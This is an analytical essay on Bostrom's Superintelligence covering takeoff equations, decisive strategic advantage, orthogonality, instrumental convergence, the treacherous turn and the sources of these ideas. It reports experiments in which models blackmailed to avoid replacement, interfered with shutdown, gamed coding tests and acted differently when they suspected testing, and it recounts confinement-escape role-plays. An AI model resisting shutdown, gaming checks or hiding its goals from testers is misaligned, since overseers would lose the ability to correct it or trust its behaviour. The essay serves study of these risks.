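All three systems start out improving at 10 per cent a year and are still fairly close together after five years. Someone with only rough measurements from those years might struggle to tell which kind of growth was under way.

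When recalcitrance falls as 10/*I*, the curve has a singularity in the mathematical sense, a point where its value is no longer finite. A real machine would reach some physical limit well before year 10, and recalcitrance would stop falling.

The box on kinetics in chapter 4 contains similar cases. Bostrom first holds recalcitrance constant and gets exponential growth. He then imagines a constant outside effort, *c*, that doubles a system's capacity every 18 months, roughly the historical rate for computing. Constant effort can produce exponential growth only if recalcitrance falls, so he sets recalcitrance at 1/*I*, where *I* is the system's intelligence. After the crossover, when the system's own effort equals the outside effort, intelligence grows at a rate of (*c* + *I*) × *I*. The next doubling takes 7.5 months instead of 18. Bostrom writes that capacity grows a thousandfold within 17.9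 months of the crossover, but the equation gives 17.97 months. Growth is so steep by then that the increase at 17.9 months is only about 260-fold.

He then remarks that this trajectory has "a positive singularity at *t* = 18 months". He set the word "singularity" aside in chapter 1, but here he uses it in an exact sense. "Positive" means that the curve heads towards plus infinity, not that the outcome is good. In the next sentence he mistakenly writes that the assumption of constant recalcitrance would fail near the physical limits of computing. Recalcitrance has been falling throughout this example, so he presumably meant that it would stop falling. He adds that both cases are only illustrations and that the actual path would depend on how recalcitrance behaved.

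### Decisive strategic advantage

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources large enough for "complete world domination". To judge whether one AI project could get such a lead, Bostrom looks at six technology races between the United States and the Soviet Union. The runner-up was about one month behind in putting a person into space, 49 months behind with the atomic bomb and 60 months behind with missiles carrying several independently targeted warheads. If those gaps are typical, a fast takeoff would usually finish before the second project began its own, while in a slow takeoff several projects would improve side by side.

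Takeoffs of moderate speed are harder to judge. Bostrom imagines a one-year takeoff, with nine months before the crossover and three after it, in which a rival starts six months behind the leader. Although the two takeoffs overlap, the leader reaches strong superintelligence three months before the rival reaches its own crossover. He compares the two projects to cyclists on a steep hill, where the gap widens once the first rider starts down the other side.

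In these equations, whether a small lead becomes dominance depends heavily on the shape of growth. If recalcitrance is constant at 10 years, a project with a six-month head start stays about 5 per cent more capable than its rival indefinitely, and only a far shorter doubling time would turn that lead into dominance. If recalcitrance falls as 10/*I*, the project is 1.5 times as capable as its rival at year 9, six times at year 9.9 and about 51 times at year 9.99. This calculation assumes that the rival learns nothing from the leader. Bostrom accepts that followers copy and spy, and that governments would probably take over any project on their territory that they thought was close to a takeoff. But he also thinks that a follower might fall too far behind to understand what it was copying.

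A project with a decisive advantage might not use it. The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 to take control of the world, although Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann were among those who advocated threatening or launching a first strike. Bostrom doubts that a superintelligent machine would be as restrained. Few people would stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, but a machine that valued twice the resources twice as much might take such risks. He calls a world with a single decision-making agency at the top a "singleton", and notes that it could be a democracy or a tyranny.

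### Where the steps came from

Most of this predates Bostrom's book. In a 1993 essay, Vinge named four ways superhuman intelligence might arise: advanced computers, networks that "wake up", close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human mind. Bostrom's second chapter covers all four and adds whole-brain emulation. He credits Vinge with the idea about networks.

Bostrom's growth curves also had precedents. In *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, a long review essay, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2015) quotes an essay that Yudkowsky first wrote in 1996. Yudkowsky supposed that computing speed doubles with every two years of work, and asked what would happen once computers did the work. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and then six months, three months and so on, so the total never exceeds four years. Yudkowsky labelled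 the end point "Singularity" and estimated that it would come in 2021. He was describing in words what Bostrom calls the case of falling recalcitrance. In an endnote to the box on kinetics, Bostrom says that a 2008 blog post by Yudkowsky discusses an example similar to his own case of constant recalcitrance. In another note, he lists attempts since 1998 to model an intelligence explosion with the economics of growth, including one by Hanson, and warns that they are better as a source of ideas than as forecasts.

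Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about the last step in 2008, in blog posts that were later collected as a book. Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which improves its own tools so well that it overtakes much of the economy. He doubted that one firm or machine could do this, because innovations spread and most growth comes from many contributors. Yudkowsky thought a machine that could rewrite itself was different, and might outpace the rest of the world. Hanson titled one of his posts "AI Go Foom", after the sound such a machine might make as it took off. Bostrom covers the same dispute in his chapters on takeoff and strategic advantage, and his view is closer to Yudkowsky's.

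In "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (2010), Chalmers gave the argument a more formal structure. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argued that, unless something prevents each step, there will be AI, AI will lead to AI+, and AI+ will lead to AI++. He concluded that, with the same qualification, there will be AI++.

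The move from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the first AI. If they use a method they can extend, as programmers can usually improve a program, further work should produce a more intelligent machine, which should be better than its makers at designing the next one. Chalmers thought in terms of decades and centuries, so his conclusion is compatible with a slow takeoff. Bostrom's formula concerns how long each stage would take, which Chalmers left fairly open.

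Yudkowsky took up that question in a 2013 paper, "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics". He asked how much more intelligent a mind would become by using its existing intelligence to improve itself. This is close to asking about recalcitrance, and he treated it as an open research problem.

Goertzel, who had organised a conference with Bostrom and knew Yudkowsky's work well, found "not really much that's new conceptually" in the book. He thought Yudkowsky had already put forward all its big ideas, though he admitted that this was not quite fair to Bostrom, who had contributed many of the details. Bostrom was open about his sources, listing nine works by Yudkowsky in his bibliography and thanking Yudkowsky, Hanson and Chalmers in his acknowledgements.

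Bostrom's details made the existing reasons to expect an explosion much easier to examine, though they added no new ones. He separated the date of human-level AI from the speed of what follows, so somebody who expected it in 2150 could still worry about a fast takeoff. The term "recalcitrance" seems to be his own, and he divided it into algorithms, content and hardware, which people could then discuss one at a time. He also used the history of arms races to connect the speed of a takeoff with the likely gap between rivals.

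Originality in this part of the book is therefore a weak explanation for the book's success, at least among readers who knew the field. An executive who had never read Vinge or Yudkowsky would have found the whole argument new. Goertzel thought Yudkowsky wrote for young enthusiasts who wanted to belong to an exclusive club, while Bostrom wrote for the "sober, buttoned-down grown-up world".

### Rising recalcitrance and the problem of measurement

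The main objection is that recalcitrance might rise. Bostrom writes that people often make the easiest improvements first. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, as in the first row of the table, the machine's growing ability only offsets the growing difficulty. Intelligence then rises at a constant rate and takes 90 years to reach 10.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who worked with Bostrom at FHI, describes a more general equation in which a quantity grows in proportion to some power of itself. A power of 1 gives exponential growth, a lower power gives slower growth, and a higher power gives a singularity, though possibly a distant one. With a power of 1.1 and a starting rate of 10 per cent a year, the singularity would take a century to arrive. So showing that recalcitrance falls would not prove that a takeoff would be fast.

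Some early readers thought Bostrom had not shown that recalcitrance would be low. *Superintelligence 6*, a discussion of chapter 4 by an online reading group on the website LessWrong, includes a comment calling the case for a faster takeoff "weak". Participants asked why a machine would reach human level without having already read most of the internet. Its developers would presumably have used any easy source of improvement, including extra hardware, long before then. One participant suggested that a less intelligent machine might be unable to read, and so would gain nothing from a library until it crossed some threshold, but this does not explain why there would be such a threshold.

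Later events support the sceptics who doubted how much a machine would gain from reading. By 2020 developers had trained language models on a large part of the public internet, and those models were still far below human level at most kinds of work. Bostrom imagined that a newly human-level machine would have a great store of unread knowledge to draw on, but developers had already used most of it to train these weaker models. His points about extra hardware and machines improving their own design do not depend on that store.

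The terms in the formula are also hard to measure. Physicists can weigh an object before they push it, but nobody can measure recalcitrance separately. Bostrom says that one could calculate it from the effort people put in and the improvement they got, but then some value of recalcitrance will fit any result. The formula therefore predicts nothing unless someone adds a claim about how recalcitrance will change. Bostrom concedes that the expression is "merely qualitative" until someone specifies how to quantify its terms.

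Whether growth in *I* looks explosive also depends on the scale. If researchers scored machines by the logarithm of *I*, exponential growth would appear as a straight line.

Chalmers answered part of this. As Goertzel explains it, Chalmers's argument holds even if "intelligence" is a confusing bundle of different abilities, as long as technology can keep improving some of the important ones. A decisive strategic advantage does not depend on a scale of intelligence either, only on whether a machine can overpower its rivals.

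Bostrom replies that even if recalcitrance rises, effort may rise faster. Even with constant recalcitrance, a machine working on its own software at electronic speed might double its ability in seconds, and a slight rise would not necessarily prevent a fast takeoff. This is a good answer to the claim that an explosion requires recalcitrance to fall, but it doesn't help if recalcitrance rises steeply. Bostrom ends the chapter more cautiously than he began it, writing that a fast or moderate takeoff "looks more likely" but that he cannot exclude a slow one.

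Measurements made in 2026 of how well AI systems do AI research are mainly evidence about the machine's share of the effort. If that share is growing, the crossover is getting closer. But a laboratory could hand over most of its research to machines and still see only steady progress if each improvement were harder to find than the last. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, separate the feedback from better software, better chip designs and greater chip production because their time lags differ, from perhaps an afternoon for an AI to rewrite a program to years for a factory to be built.

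To estimate recalcitrance, researchers would have to compare progress with all the inputs, including people, machines and computing power. Bostrom makes a similar point in a note about Moore's law, the long-running doubling of computing power per dollar roughly every 18 months. The semiconductor industry kept up that pace by spending more money and employing more people, so progress per unit of effort was slower than the doubling rate.

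## The control problem and how much of it was new

A fast takeoff would be good news if the resulting machine did what people wanted. In chapters 7 and 8 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom explains why it might not, and in several later chapters he asks what anyone could do about that. His argument applies even to a machine that doesn't hate people or resent working for them, as long as it is very capable, its goal leaves out most of what people care about, and nobody notices the problem while they can still correct it.

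### The orthogonality thesis

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. If it is true, a machine much more intelligent than people would not necessarily be wiser and kinder too. The name comes from geometry, where a point's position on one axis of a graph does not limit its position on the other.

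In *The Superintelligent Will*, a paper that shares its title with the book's seventh chapter, Bostrom (2012) imagines a machine whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, and another whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. He thinks either would be easier to build than a machine with human values, because their goals are much simpler.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis depends on a narrow meaning of "intelligence", by which he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. He borrows an example from the moral philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, and Bostrom does not dispute that, because the man might still be a superb planner. So a philosopher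 who believes that fully rational beings would recognise moral truths and act on them can accept the thesis, as long as a machine could plan brilliantly without being fully rational in that sense.

Bostrom also allows exceptions. A very simple mind may have no room for a complicated goal, and an intelligent machine that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He adds in a footnote that the thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and that giving a superintelligence any particular goal might still be hard.

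Goertzel thought this made the thesis uninteresting, because the laws of physics also allow a person's head to reassemble itself as a three-headed robotic chicken, and that is no reason to plan for it. He wanted to know which goals real machines would have, given that people would build, teach and use them instead of picking minds at random. The thesis can't answer that question, but it has a more modest use against the claim that we needn't worry because a superintelligence would be too wise to do harm. If intelligence is possible without benevolence, even in principle, people who make that claim need to explain why they expect a superintelligence to have both.

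### Instrumental convergence

Bostrom argues that even a machine built to count sand could be dangerous, because agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate ones. He calls this instrumental convergence and discusses five such intermediate goals: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources.

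Keeping one's goals is the least familiar of these. If somebody reprograms the pi machine to grow roses, it will calculate fewer digits of pi, so its present goal gives it a reason to prevent the change. Bostrom considers keeping its goals more basic than survival for software, because software can copy itself and the survival of a particular copy need not matter as long as the others share its goal.

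There are exceptions here too. A machine might change its own goals so that it valued keeping its word, because others could then safely make deals with it if they could verify the change. A machine with powerful rivals might find that they had already taken all the resources worth having. Bostrom therefore makes his strongest claim about a machine without serious rivals. It could send self-copying probes to gather resources from other star systems, and would need to supply the resources only for the first successful probe.

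Goertzel complained that nobody knows how many agents the instrumental convergence thesis covers. A "wide range" could mean 90 per cent of possible minds or a hundredth of one per cent. He compared Bostrom to a dog who assumes that super-intelligent dogs will want sex, meat and running around in fields. The complaint about vagueness is fair. Bostrom's 2012 definition refers to "many intelligent agents", and the book changes this to "a broad spectrum of situated intelligent agents", which is no easier to test.

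Goertzel had a better objection, based on competition. If several powerful machines competed, those that preserved their current goals might lose to those that were free to design quite different successors. This is a good reason to doubt that all advanced machines would guard their goals. It gives less reason to doubt that they would seek resources, because the winners would need plenty of them.

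### The Riemann hypothesis as a final goal

Bostrom gives the example of an AI whose only final goal is the seemingly harmless one of settling the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and says that all the interesting zeros of a certain function lie on a single line, which has consequences for how evenly the prime numbers are spread. To settle it, the AI turns the Solar System, including the bodies of the people who wanted to know the answer, into "computronium", matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible.

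Suppose the machine's utility is 1 if it settles the hypothesis correctly and 0 otherwise. More computing power would improve its chances, so it has a reason to acquire more. People could lower its chances by switching it off or giving it different work, so it has a reason to stop them. They are also made of atoms it could use, so it could have a reason to harm them without being hostile.

The machine might not stop when it had a proof. Bostrom explains why in a footnote about an AI told to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can count them again and then test whether the count was right, because it can never be completely certain. The same applies to a proof. Suppose each independent check cuts the remaining chance of a mistake to a tenth. After *n* checks the chance is 10^−*n*, and one more check would add 0.9 × 10^−*n* to the machine's expected utility. This gain soon becomes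 tiny, but it is always more than zero. If the machine doesn't have to give up anything it values in order to check, it will go on checking and gathering the resources to do so.

The designers could subtract a millionth of a unit of utility for each check, in which case the machine would stop after six. This fixes the fault in theory, but only because the designers thought of it, and a fixed penalty per check would not prevent the machine from making six enormous ones. They would have to include a penalty for every loss that people would mind.

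The example predates the book. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, called it the "Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe", and the Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* says the idea may go back to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Yudkowsky was less worried by it than Bostrom. He thought that a machine working on the hypothesis as a favour to somebody would see that destroying the Solar System defeated the purpose, and that making the proof a machine's only final goal would take "sheer gibbering stupidity". He also thought that a machine would have no further reason to exist once it had achieved a goal that nothing could undo. This assumes that the machine would know it had succeeded, but Bostrom's paperclip maker is never quite sure.

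On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Alpöge found it working with Claude, the company's AI model, and released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check every step. A day later, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library certified that the proof was correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). No ordinary paper accompanied it. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

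An AI has therefore helped to settle the question in Bostrom's example without destroying the Solar System. This neither refutes nor confirms the example, because nobody built the kind of machine it describes. Bostrom's machine has no final goal except settling the question and is powerful enough to overcome all resistance, while Claude worked for months under the guidance of an expert who wanted a proof. His machine might also carry on after it had the answer, so the example does not depend on the problem needing a planet's worth of computing.

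What happened is closer to the case that Yudkowsky thought safe, in which the proof is a favour to somebody. The same is true of an earlier attempt described in Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), in which a member of staff asked Claude to take on the Riemann hypothesis that summer. Claude did not prove it, but improved a long-standing bound on how many of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the line where Riemann conjectured they all lie.

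### Perverse instantiation and the treacherous turn

Bostrom uses the term "perverse instantiation" for cases where a machine satisfies its goal in a way its programmers did not intend. In his example, a machine told to make people smile paralyses their faces into permanent grins. When its programmers forbid it to interfere with facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. When they tell it to make people happy, it puts electrodes in their pleasure centres. Each correction leaves another unwanted route open. A superintelligent machine might understand that nobody meant this, but it would not act differently unless its goal referred to what people meant.

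Goertzel agreed that a short formula leaves out most of what people mean by a word like "happy". He thought the problem was specific to machines that maximise an explicit score. A system that learned values by interacting with people might avoid it, he thought, though he admitted it could also learn the wrong lessons.

Bostrom distrusts the precaution of testing a machine while it is still weak, because of what he calls the treacherous turn. A weak machine with a bad goal has reason to cooperate, since its makers would correct it or switch it off if it misbehaved. It cooperates more as it comes to understand its position better. Once it is strong enough to win, it turns on them "without warning or provocation".

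Suppose half of all new machines have bad goals, and a bad machine that doesn't hide them gives itself away in one test out of 20. It would have only about a 0.6 per cent chance of passing 100 tests in a row. If a machine did pass them all, the chance that it was bad would fall from 50 per cent to about 0.6 per cent. But if bad machines recognise the tests and behave well throughout, they pass as often as good ones do, and the chance stays at 50 per cent even after 100 perfect results.

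The argument is frustrating for an engineer because it implies that good behaviour is not evidence of good goals. Goertzel replied that there was no particular reason to expect such a turn, and that researchers could look for the conditions that cause one by experimenting on machines less intelligent than people.

### Experiments in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 language models could plan, use software and reason about their own situation well enough for researchers to test this. In some experiments, researchers gave models a job and access to company email in a fictional workplace, then let them discover that they were about to be replaced. Models from several developers sometimes resorted to blackmail. In other experiments, models interfered with a shutdown mechanism so they could finish a set of problems.

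These results are roughly what instrumental convergence would predict, but they are weaker evidence than they sound. Researchers had often designed the scenarios to leave the model few other ways to reach its goal. In some follow-up tests, the model largely stopped interfering when it was told clearly that allowing the shutdown took priority, so some of the interference may have come from confusion about which instruction mattered most.

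The evidence is strongest for goals satisfied in unwanted ways. When developers rewarded models for code that passed automatic tests, the models sometimes learned to pass the tests without solving the problem, and they did this in ordinary use as well as in experiments. These failures are much less dramatic than Bostrom's example of an AI that makes people smile by paralysing their faces into a permanent grin, but in both cases the system meets the stated goal without doing what its designers intended.

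Several models also behaved better when they had reason to think they were being tested, and some wrote in their reasoning that they suspected a test. This undermines safety testing in the way the calculation above suggests. It still falls far short of a treacherous turn, since no experiment has shown a model hiding a long-term plan until it was strong enough to carry it out. Researchers could not safely run an experiment with a model that strong.

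Experiments have also complicated the orthogonality thesis. Researchers trained models on one narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code without mentioning it, and some of those models then gave malicious answers on unrelated subjects. Goals and habits in these systems seem to be linked, so they vary less freely in practice than the thesis allows in principle. This supports Goertzel's view that the practical question is the important one, although the linked behaviors in this case were harmful.

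### Limiting capability or choosing motivation

In chapter 9, Bostrom sorts the remedies into two classes. Capability control limits what a machine can do, which can mean confining it to a sealed computer, rewarding it for cooperating, keeping its hardware slow, or installing tripwires that shut it down at the first sign of trouble. Motivation selection shapes what the machine tries to do. Its makers might write its rules or goals directly, give it modest ambitions, or start with a mind that already has decent values, such as a copy of a human brain, and make that mind more intelligent.

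Bostrom regards capability control as, at best, a temporary measure. A limit has to hold against everything the machine attempts, and the machine may be much cleverer than the people who designed the limit. Vinge had already argued in 1993 that confinement would fail against a mind that thought a million times faster than its keepers. In 2002 Yudkowsky played a confined AI in two online conversations, and both times persuaded the other person to let him out. Choosing the right motivation would remove the need for limits, but if treacherous turns are possible, nobody can confirm that the motivation is right by watching how the machine behaves. A cautious project would therefore want to limit the machine's capabilities as well as choose its motivation.

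The classification makes it easier to see why some attractive ideas fail. Brundage's (2015) review for *Futures*, *Taking superintelligence seriously*, highlighted Bostrom's treatment of "oracles", machines that only answer questions. An oracle whose final goal is to give correct answers has the same reasons as the Riemann machine to seek more computing power, even though it sounds safe because it does so little.

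The most ambitious form of motivation selection is what Bostrom calls indirect normativity. The machine's makers give it a procedure for working out what people would want, instead of specifying what is good themselves. Bostrom argues that people have often been badly wrong about morality, so building today's moral opinions into a superintelligence might make today's mistakes permanent.

His main example is coherent extrapolated volition, which comes from Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Yudkowsky begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, when it is actually in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request, but in an important sense Fred wants box B, and he would say so if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky extends this to all of humanity, arguing that the machine should act on "our wish if we knew more,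 thought faster", and were more like the people we wish to be.

People would still disagree, so the machine acts only where their extrapolated wishes fit together. A strong and settled preference held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60 per cent. A wish to prevent something should also count for more than a wish to bring it about. If the wishes are too chaotic to predict, the machine is supposed to ask a programmer or shut itself down.

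The proposal is far from a design. Yudkowsky calls the central calculation "something complicated". He thought the hardest part of the job was building a system that would reliably pursue any intended goal without wiping out humanity, rather than choosing a good goal. Indirect normativity does not solve that problem, because a machine could do as much damage by misunderstanding the instruction to find out what people want as by misunderstanding the instruction to make them smile.

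### The dates

Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI* thirteen years before *Superintelligence*. "Friendly AI" was his term for a machine whose goals would be good for people. He writes there that some subgoals are "convergent across multiple possible supergoals", and that they will appear even if nobody designs them. His examples include self-improvement, protecting one's present goals and turning human bodies into computronium, or matter optimized for computing. He also gives the main exceptions, such as a machine whose goal is to destroy itself.

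His conclusion was more optimistic than Bostrom's. He wrote that convergent subgoals were "not a killer problem", because a subgoal has no "magical powers" to override a machine's other values. A Friendly machine would not dismantle people for their atoms, even if the atoms were useful. Bostrom could agree with all of this and still worry, because he doubted that the first powerful machine would be friendly.

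Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, gave the idea its best-known early form in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007). He argued that machines with harmless goals could still do harm, because almost any sufficiently advanced system would try to improve itself, protect its goals, avoid damage and acquire resources unless its designers explicitly counteracted these tendencies. He posted the paper in November 2007, published it the following February in a conference volume that Goertzel had co-edited, and presented it in Memphis on 3 March 2008, according to the transcript *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009).

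Bostrom called Omohundro's work "pioneering" and said the underlying idea of his own thesis was the same. He objected to the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He pointed out that filling in a tax return helps people achieve many different goals, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

Some of the ideas are older than Yudkowsky's work. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in 1960 that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine was the one they really wanted. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. If he was right, a machine could learn every fact without acquiring a new aim, which would support the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom mentions Hume's view but deliberately avoids relying on it.

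| Idea | Yudkowsky | Other predecessors | Bostrom before the book | New in the book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence does not determine goals | 2001, taken for granted in the Riemann example | Hume | 2003; named in 2012 | Very little |
| Different goals lead to similar means | 2001, as "convergent subgoals" | Omohundro, 2007 | Named in 2012 | A slightly different definition |
| Goals satisfied in unwanted ways | 2001 and 2004 | Wiener, 1960 | | The name and a series of cases |
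| Good behaviour that hides bad goals | 2001, as the result of an accident | | 2012, briefly | The name and a full argument |
| The machine works out what people would want | 2001 in outline; 2004 in detail | | 2003, in a remark about ethics | A general category with several versions |
| Limiting what a machine can do | 2002 | Vinge, 1993 | 2012 | The contrast with choosing its motivation |

The treacherous turn is the idea most likely to be new. In 2001 Yudkowsky described a "Nightmare Scenario" in which a young AI makes an innocent mistake that wrecks its goals. The programmers miss the mistake, and by the time they could detect the damage, the AI is clever enough to hide it. But he mostly expected laboratories to see many small failures before a large one, and wrote that "we won't be blindsided by a Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe". In Bostrom's version the machine's goal is wrong from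 the start, so no accident is needed, and the absence of small failures is part of the danger. He had reached this idea by 2012, in a paper that ends with a machine that cooperates until it expects to calculate more digits of pi by destroying humanity, at which point its behaviour would "instantly take a sinister turn". In the book he names the idea and explains why it makes tests unreliable.

The publication dates support crediting Bostrom with the orthogonality thesis more than one might expect. Yudkowsky clearly accepted something like it in 2001, since his Riemann example assumes that a brilliant machine can have a foolish goal. Bostrom stated it as a general claim, loosely at first. In 2003 he wrote that artificial minds "need not have humanlike motives", and gave the example of a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips and which resists any attempt to change that goal.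 Yudkowsky used paperclips for the same purpose a year later. Both men had been on the Extropian list since the 1990s, so publication dates can't establish who thought of anything first.

### Goertzel, Khatchadourian and Brundage on originality

Goertzel claimed in the body of his essay that every big idea in the book had appeared earlier in Yudkowsky's work, but in the abstract he claimed only that "nearly all" of the core ideas had appeared there "previously or concurrently". The dates fit the abstract better. Yudkowsky clearly wrote about convergent goals and coherent extrapolated volition before Bostrom did. In 2004 he also imagined an AI, trained to make people smile, that covers the Solar System with tiny smiley faces, which is nearly the same as Bostrom's smiling example. But Bostrom seems to have been the first to publish the general statement of orthogonality and the full argument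 for the treacherous turn.

Khatchadourian agreed that deep originality was not the point of the book, but he gave Bostrom more credit than Goertzel did for organizing the ideas. He thought they might otherwise never have survived outside the "half-crazy Internet ecosystem" where they began. This is probably too generous, since by 2010 Omohundro had already published some of the ideas in a conference volume and Chalmers had published some in a philosophy journal.

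Brundage found some parts of the book more novel than others. He counted the combination of orthogonality and instrumental convergence among its critical insights, and thought Bostrom had explained much about why simple safety measures would fail. The later chapters on strategy impressed him less. In them, Bostrom proposes that society should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Brundage thought this was hard to disagree with but of little help in deciding which technologies those were. He was also unsure that saying superintelligence should benefit all of humanity was much of an advance, since people had long called for technology to be designed with values in mind.

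So Brundage gave the most credit to the chapters that Goertzel thought came from Yudkowsky. Goertzel was comparing the book with Yudkowsky's essays and mailing-list posts, while Brundage's reference list includes nothing by Yudkowsky. It also omits Bostrom's 2012 paper, which had already combined the two theses.

Synthesis counts as a contribution if the combined argument does something its parts could not. Orthogonality alone allows for machines with strange goals, but they might be weak or easy to correct. Instrumental convergence gives a machine reasons to seek resources, but it might also care about people. A fast takeoff could happen to a machine with excellent goals. Bostrom combined these claims with the treacherous turn, which answers the suggestion that people could test the machine first. A critic then has to say which step fails. This is useful, and much of analytic philosophy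 consists of showing how claims depend on one another. Even Goertzel thought that Bostrom had never before assembled his ideas "nearly so systematically and cohesively".

But arranging arguments does not make them more likely to be true. Goertzel thought Bostrom's case was no stronger than earlier versions. He also noted that chapter 8 is titled "Is the default outcome doom?" although, in his view, Bostrom shows only that doom is possible. A chain of plausible steps can easily seem more convincing than it should. Someone who gives each of five independent steps an 80 per cent chance of being right should give the whole chain only about 33 per cent, though that is still very high for a risk of extinction.

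The new material in these chapters in 2014 was mostly names, classifications and one improved argument. The book's synthesis explains more of its success than the new material does, because executives no longer had to piece the case together from a conference volume, two or three journals and a decade of online essays. Yet most of those sources had been free to read for years, and few executives or officials had looked for them.

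## What the Oxford affiliation contributed

Bostrom's book cost money, unlike most of Yudkowsky's essays, but it carried Oxford's name twice, once for the author and once for the publisher. Anyone who sees the cover can take such an affiliation as a sign that somebody has checked the author and perhaps the argument. The affiliation also gives the author a network of colleagues, visitors and donors, who may read a draft, offer a platform or pay for research, though this network extends only to people who meet the author or know somebody who has.

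### The professorship, the institute and the press

By 2014 Bostrom was a professor at Oxford. His only duty, according to Khatchadourian, was to direct FHI, whose researchers did not have to teach. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a history by one of its first employees, calls it surprising that the institute ever started. Academic funders like subjects with prestige, a track record and a clear home in one discipline, and FHI's had none of these. James Martin paid for its first years and argued for it on his visits to Oxford. FHI's staff used to say that Bostrom won Martin over at a dinner for donors. Ough (2025), in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, could not confirm this, because Martin had died and Bostrom no longer remembered which dinner was which.

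FHI therefore existed mainly because Martin, a rich futurist, liked its subject. An academic from another department told Ough that the university's philosophers "didn't have much regard for" the work, though a reader who saw "Oxford" on the cover might have assumed they admired it. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of FHI, said that the faculty valued heavily cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". Bostrom already had a British Academy fellowship at Oxford when Martin's gift arrived, so the money does not explain how he got there.

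The university also influenced how FHI wrote. In the early years the institute had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and Sandberg recalls strong pressure to write "academically legible" papers. Some of that pressure came from the hiring panels, which included faculty members. Between November 2005 and July 2007 FHI produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and chapters, and five books, and Sandberg concedes that it may have done a fair amount of this work to satisfy grants. Bostrom wanted academic respectability long before he reached Oxford, but his job there required it, so some of the credit for the book's tone may belong to the university.

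Oxford University Press normally sends a scholarly manuscript to outside experts, and a committee of Oxford academics, the Delegates, has to approve it. Approval means that specialists thought the book competent and worth publishing, not that they necessarily agreed with it. The press also had sales staff, contacts with reviewers and a blog. It has not released the experts' reports on *Superintelligence* or said what it spent on publicity, so outsiders can't tell how much the expert review or the publicity helped the book.

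*Global Catastrophic Risks*, the 2008 collection that Bostrom co-edited, shows that the press's name was not enough by itself to produce the later book's reception. The collection includes a long chapter by Yudkowsky on the dangers of AI, and he also spoke at FHI's conference on the same theme that year. His case therefore had an Oxford imprint and an Oxford editor six years before *Superintelligence*, but it caused no comparable stir among executives. This doesn't show that the imprint was useless, because a chapter in a thick book about asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war is easy to overlook.

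### Who noticed the name

Khatchadourian writes in the first sentence of his profile that Bostrom "holds an appointment at Oxford", and Fitch introduces Bostrom with his Oxford titles. This is weak evidence that Oxford's name impressed anyone, because journalists mention nearly every professor's university.

Better evidence comes from a critic of Bostrom's framing. In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, Pueyo (2018), an ecologist in Barcelona, objected that researchers treated superintelligence as a technical problem when it was also a political one. He argued that a machine perfectly aligned with capitalist markets could still be disastrous for people. He knew the subject "might seem fanciful", so he told readers that recognised scholars and important people in the AI industry took it seriously, and that institutes at Oxford and Cambridge were studying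 it. He had no reason to flatter Bostrom, and presumably mentioned the two universities because he expected them to reassure readers. But he also mentioned the industry, and he traced the framing he disliked to Yudkowsky's work of 2001.

In advertising the book on its Oxford website, the Future of Humanity Institute called the author "Professor Nick Bostrom" and then quoted Gates, Musk and the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, in that order. By then, famous readers were probably adding more to Bostrom's credibility than his university was. Oxford may have mattered most to the first few of them, since later readers could rely on earlier ones. This effect would be hard to detect, because people seldom explain why they opened a book.

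Khatchadourian also gives a reason to doubt that Oxford's name was enough. He writes that in early 2015 newer institutes brought an "additional gloss of respectability" to Bostrom's ideas, because the people speaking up were "no longer just former Extropians", and he gives Martin Rees as an example of someone with proper credentials. Bostrom had been an Oxford professor for about seven years by then, but Khatchadourian still seems to have counted him among the former Extropians.

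### Conferences, drafts and donors

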